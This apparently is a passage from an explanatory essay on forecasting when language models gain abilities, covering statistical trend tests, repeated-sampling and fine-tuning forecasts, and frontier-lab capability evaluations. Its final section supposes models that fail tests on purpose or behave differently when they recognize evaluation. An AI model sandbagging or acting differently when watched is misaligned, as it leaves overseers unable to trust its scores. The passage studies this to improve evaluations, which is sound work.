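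Moving the window one step drops model 1 and adds model 5, so the variance rises if model 5 lies further from the trend than model 1 did. The later steps compare model 6 with 2, 7 with 3 and 8 with 4. If the deviations are pure chance, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, and the variance rises at all four steps in 1 case out of 16. By comparison, five unrelated values would increase at every step in only 1 case out of 120.

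Even a Kendall's τ of 1, the strongest trend possible, appears by chance about 6% of the time, so it does not meet the usual 5% significance threshold. If the seventh model already has the ability, only six models and three windows come before the jump, and a perfect trend then appears by chance 1 time in 4.

Windows that don't overlap avoid this problem but leave only two values to compare. If the deviations are normally distributed, their variance across the four larger models would have to be 6.4 times their variance across the four smaller ones to meet the 5% standard. In the fold example, the variance rose only fivefold by r = 0.04, when noise was already likely to tip the system. A rise in autocorrelation would be even harder to detect, because a window of four models contains only three pairs of neighbours.

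Training ten seeds at each size would remove the need for windows, but the 95% confidence interval for the variance at each size would still run from about half the estimate to more than three times it.

### When the recipe changes too

All this assumes that the eight models differ only in size. Successive releases from a laboratory also differ in training text, methods and purpose, and any of these can change a score.

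A recent series of Anthropic models shows how uneven the results can be. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists scores on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. But on Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of ordinary progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it a full set of general skills. If so, the 12.5-point rise from Mythos 5 could reflect a change of purpose, and a variance computed over the three models would combine the effect of that change with the effects of other differences between the models.

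Release dates are also a poor axis, because the pace of progress changes. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates that Anthropic's capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for this estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. A forecast that assumed the old pace would predict that an ability arrives later than it does.

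### Counting one success in 100,000

The methods that do forecast across model sizes detect weak forms of the ability itself. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had each model answer a question repeatedly until one or two answers passed, or until it had made about 100,000 attempts. If the first pass comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000.

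They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. If the loss on each token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power of model size N, then

success rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants that depend on the task. On a chart of log(−log(success rate)) against log N, this curve is a straight line, so a few small models are enough to fix it.

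Suppose the success rate is 0.001% at 100 million parameters and 0.1% at 1 billion. Then −ln(success rate) falls from 11.5 to 6.9, so a tenfold increase in size cuts it to 60% of its previous value. If each further tenfold increase does the same, it will be 4.1 at 10 billion parameters, a success rate of 1.6%, and the success rate will reach 8.3% at 100 billion. An ordinary test of 100 questions would probably have shown no successes for either of the first two models.

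Hu and colleagues fitted the curve to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They made one forecast from the average success rate and another from a separate curve for each question, because the success rate on easy questions can approach 100% while the rate on hard ones is still near zero. For questions that the small models almost never passed, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the right answer.

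| Task | Training text | Actual rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming | Mixed | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | Mixed | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | Mixed | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05% error given in the abstract comes from the best of the four forecasts for individual questions. The worst, for films, was 19% too high. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used for fitting. Performance on the three tasks also hadn't improved sharply yet, and the 2.4-billion-parameter model still failed at least 94% of the time. The experiment therefore confirmed that tiny success rates grow in an orderly way over a small increase in model size, but not that they can be used to predict a jump.

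Some tasks don't follow the straight line. On five of eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns, models improved faster and faster as they grew, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues prove that when a task requires many steps in a row, improvement slows down as models grow, so the steps can't explain the acceleration. Easy steps improve first, and then the hardest one limits the success rate. The researchers suspect that a network contains several ways of solving a task and that a better one takes over at some size. The curve they derived from this idea fitted the data well, though they call their test of the idea superficial.

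The trend in overall success rate across small models can fail to warn of a later jump. Suppose a model can solve a task by a crude method or a better one. For the crude method, −ln(success rate) is 6 at 1 billion parameters and shrinks by 10% with each tenfold increase in size. For the better method, it starts at 12 but shrinks by 60%. At 1 billion parameters, nearly every success comes from the crude method, at a rate of 0.25%. A forecaster who extends that trend expects 0.8% at 100 billion parameters, but the better method would succeed 15% of the time at that size. Measuring the overall success rate more precisely at 1 billion parameters wouldn't have helped, because the better method contributed almost nothing to it.

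The technique also doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, where guessing hides small improvements. It is laborious for the hardest tasks, because a model that fails a question 100,000 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 0.003%.

Anthropic's Firefox test is a natural place to look for such warnings. Opus 4.6 already succeeded occasionally, but someone would also have needed the tiny success rates of earlier models built in much the same way to forecast how much better Mythos Preview would do.

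### Bringing an ability out early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took a different approach. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. They found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise have it, and that more examples bring it out earlier still. Their forecast runs this effect backwards:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all score at chance, and note the loss of each on its training text.
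2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, then test them.
3. For each amount of data, D, find the loss E at which scores leave the chance level.
4. Fit a curve to how E changes with D, and extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

The score is a flat line followed by a slope, and the starting point moves with the logarithm of the amount of data:

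score = A·max(E − loss, 0) + B

E = k·(log D)^α + C

The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to all the results at once. Suppose that α is 1, and that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 with 8,000 examples and at 2.1 with 500. Extending the line to 5 examples suggests that the ability would appear at a loss of about 1.93. Someone who can forecast a planned model's loss can then tell whether it will be above or below 1.93.

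They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using four benchmarks. Two were the exam questions and school maths problems that Du and colleagues had used in their study of loss thresholds. The others were CommonsenseQA, on everyday knowledge, and CoLA, on whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss.

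To see how far ahead they could forecast, the researchers left out the small model's later checkpoints and repeated the forecast. On the exam questions, it still worked when the first model with the ability had used 4.3 times as much training compute as the best model used for the forecast. The figure was 3.9 for the maths problems, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for everyday knowledge. The maths result is less reliable than its figure suggests, because one forecast between two successful ones failed.

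Even a tolerance of 0.1 covers a wide range of model sizes. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems that Llama 2 models almost always failed. They forecast that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. A model with that loss would have about 325 billion parameters, with an interval from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast, because the Llama 2 family has no model that large.

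Larger models had already learned all four benchmarks in the main test. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict when an ability will emerge, but not how often it would predict one that never emerges. Measuring that rate would require an equivalent of Howe's blocked runs, such as a family of models whose training text lacks what a model needs to learn the task.

Fine-tuning also requires examples of the task. For a dangerous ability, a developer would have to collect such examples and train small models to do harm. Snell and colleagues add that the method may work less well when a task combines many skills, as an AI agent's work often does. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something already there.

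### Whether scores still follow from loss

Both methods used models far smaller than today's, and both assume that a model's loss indicates its abilities. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports that assumption only under fairly narrow conditions.

The main evidence against predictable trends comes from Lourie and colleagues, who found them in only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, or were too noisy to show a trend. Measuring the loss on a different text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better for a given task. CommonsenseQA, one of the benchmarks in the fine-tuning study, followed a clean trend in one set of experiments and went up and down in another. Some of these failures may come from the experimental set-up, since one task showed no trend in one of the studies only because the models tested covered too small a range of losses.

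The evidence that loss tracks ability comes from comparisons that hold the training data fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others in which the relationship held even when model size, architecture and tokenization all changed. This removes one doubt Snell and colleagues had about their own method, which they had tried on only one kind of architecture. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks.

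A developer can therefore rely on loss more safely within a family of models that share their training data than from one release to the next. Snell and colleagues also found that a second version of OpenLLaMA, which differed only in its training text, gained the exam ability earlier than the first, even when they measured the loss of both on the same outside text. They correctly forecast this order with their method, but they needed new fine-tuning runs on the second family.

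Other methods predict accuracy without using the loss, or combine the loss with other data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a formula to predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, and extends it to success rates on programming problems when a model has several attempts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to continue a model's accuracy curve from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

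That improvement is useful for planning, but average error is a poor measure of warnings. Missing a 40-point jump on one of the 66 tasks would add only 0.6 points to the average. A test of warnings would have to score two groups of tasks separately from the rest: those that jumped, and those where the forecaster predicted a jump that didn't happen.

Another option, which Berti and colleagues attribute to Zhang and others, is to find simpler tasks whose scores in small models correlate with the later ability. Laboratories do something similar in practice, since many of their tests cover only part of what a dangerous project would require.

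### What laboratory tests can foresee

Laboratories mostly test a finished model and compare it with the one before. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with new ones. One reason is that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had ruled out the higher rating for the previous model.

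A list of the weaknesses that keep a model from having an ability gives better warning than a single score. Evaluators can watch the weaknesses disappear before the whole ability appears, much as they can watch for Howe's previous-token head. This works only if the weaknesses disappear one at a time and over more than one release.

Expert teams worked on difficult biology projects with the help of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still wrong about which ideas were new. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it hadn't reached the higher threshold. But he expects that someone will eventually find a way around these failures, and he isn't convinced that the tests will catch such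 a step change in advance. He also asks what result would have counted as reaching that threshold.

He has a good case. Two estimates, 8.4 and 15, can't show whether progress is steady or speeding up, and if the obstacle is one missing piece, scores may rise gradually until somebody supplies it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limitation in its discussion of dangerous behaviour, which is that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. After training Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores from Opus 4.6.

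Even when change is gradual, it can be hard to tell whether it has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and the Opus 5.5 system card reports no sustained doubling of the pace that the company could attribute to AI. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a 1.97x speed-up.

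The estimate's interval runs from 1.3 to 3, so the true value could be above or below 2. The review also came almost four months after the date it assessed, which limits its value as a warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't do much better.

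The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models already score near the top. If one model gets 95%, a far better one can gain only 5 points, so a large improvement in ability would look small. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Harder tasks leave room for higher scores, but they start a new series with no earlier scores for comparison.

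### Models that recognize a test

Scores from successive models are comparable only if each model treats the test the same way. Models increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, which can distort a trend in either direction.

Suppose a model fails on purpose whenever it recognizes a test. Its real success rate is 30% and it recognizes 10% of tests, so it scores 27%. Its successor's real success rate is twice as high, at 60%, but it recognizes 60% of tests, so its score falls to 24%.

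A model's score can also jump because it detects more often that it is being graded. For example, a model might succeed 40% of the time in ordinary use but 60% of the time when it detects a test. If the share of tests it detects rises from 10% to 80%, its score rises from 42% to 56%, even though its performance in ordinary use hasn't changed.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model showed hints of recognizing evaluations and tended to reason about how its answers would be graded. Both seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour, but Anthropic called them trends worth watching. The company's later risk report lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

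Mowshowitz thinks the company underrates the problem for tests of whether a model behaves well, particularly if the model is dangerous. The risk for tests of ability is narrower, since the score changes only if the model holds back or tries harder. Evaluators can check for part of this by reporting how often each model shows signs of recognizing the test and scoring those attempts separately, but they would still miss a model that recognizes the test without showing it.
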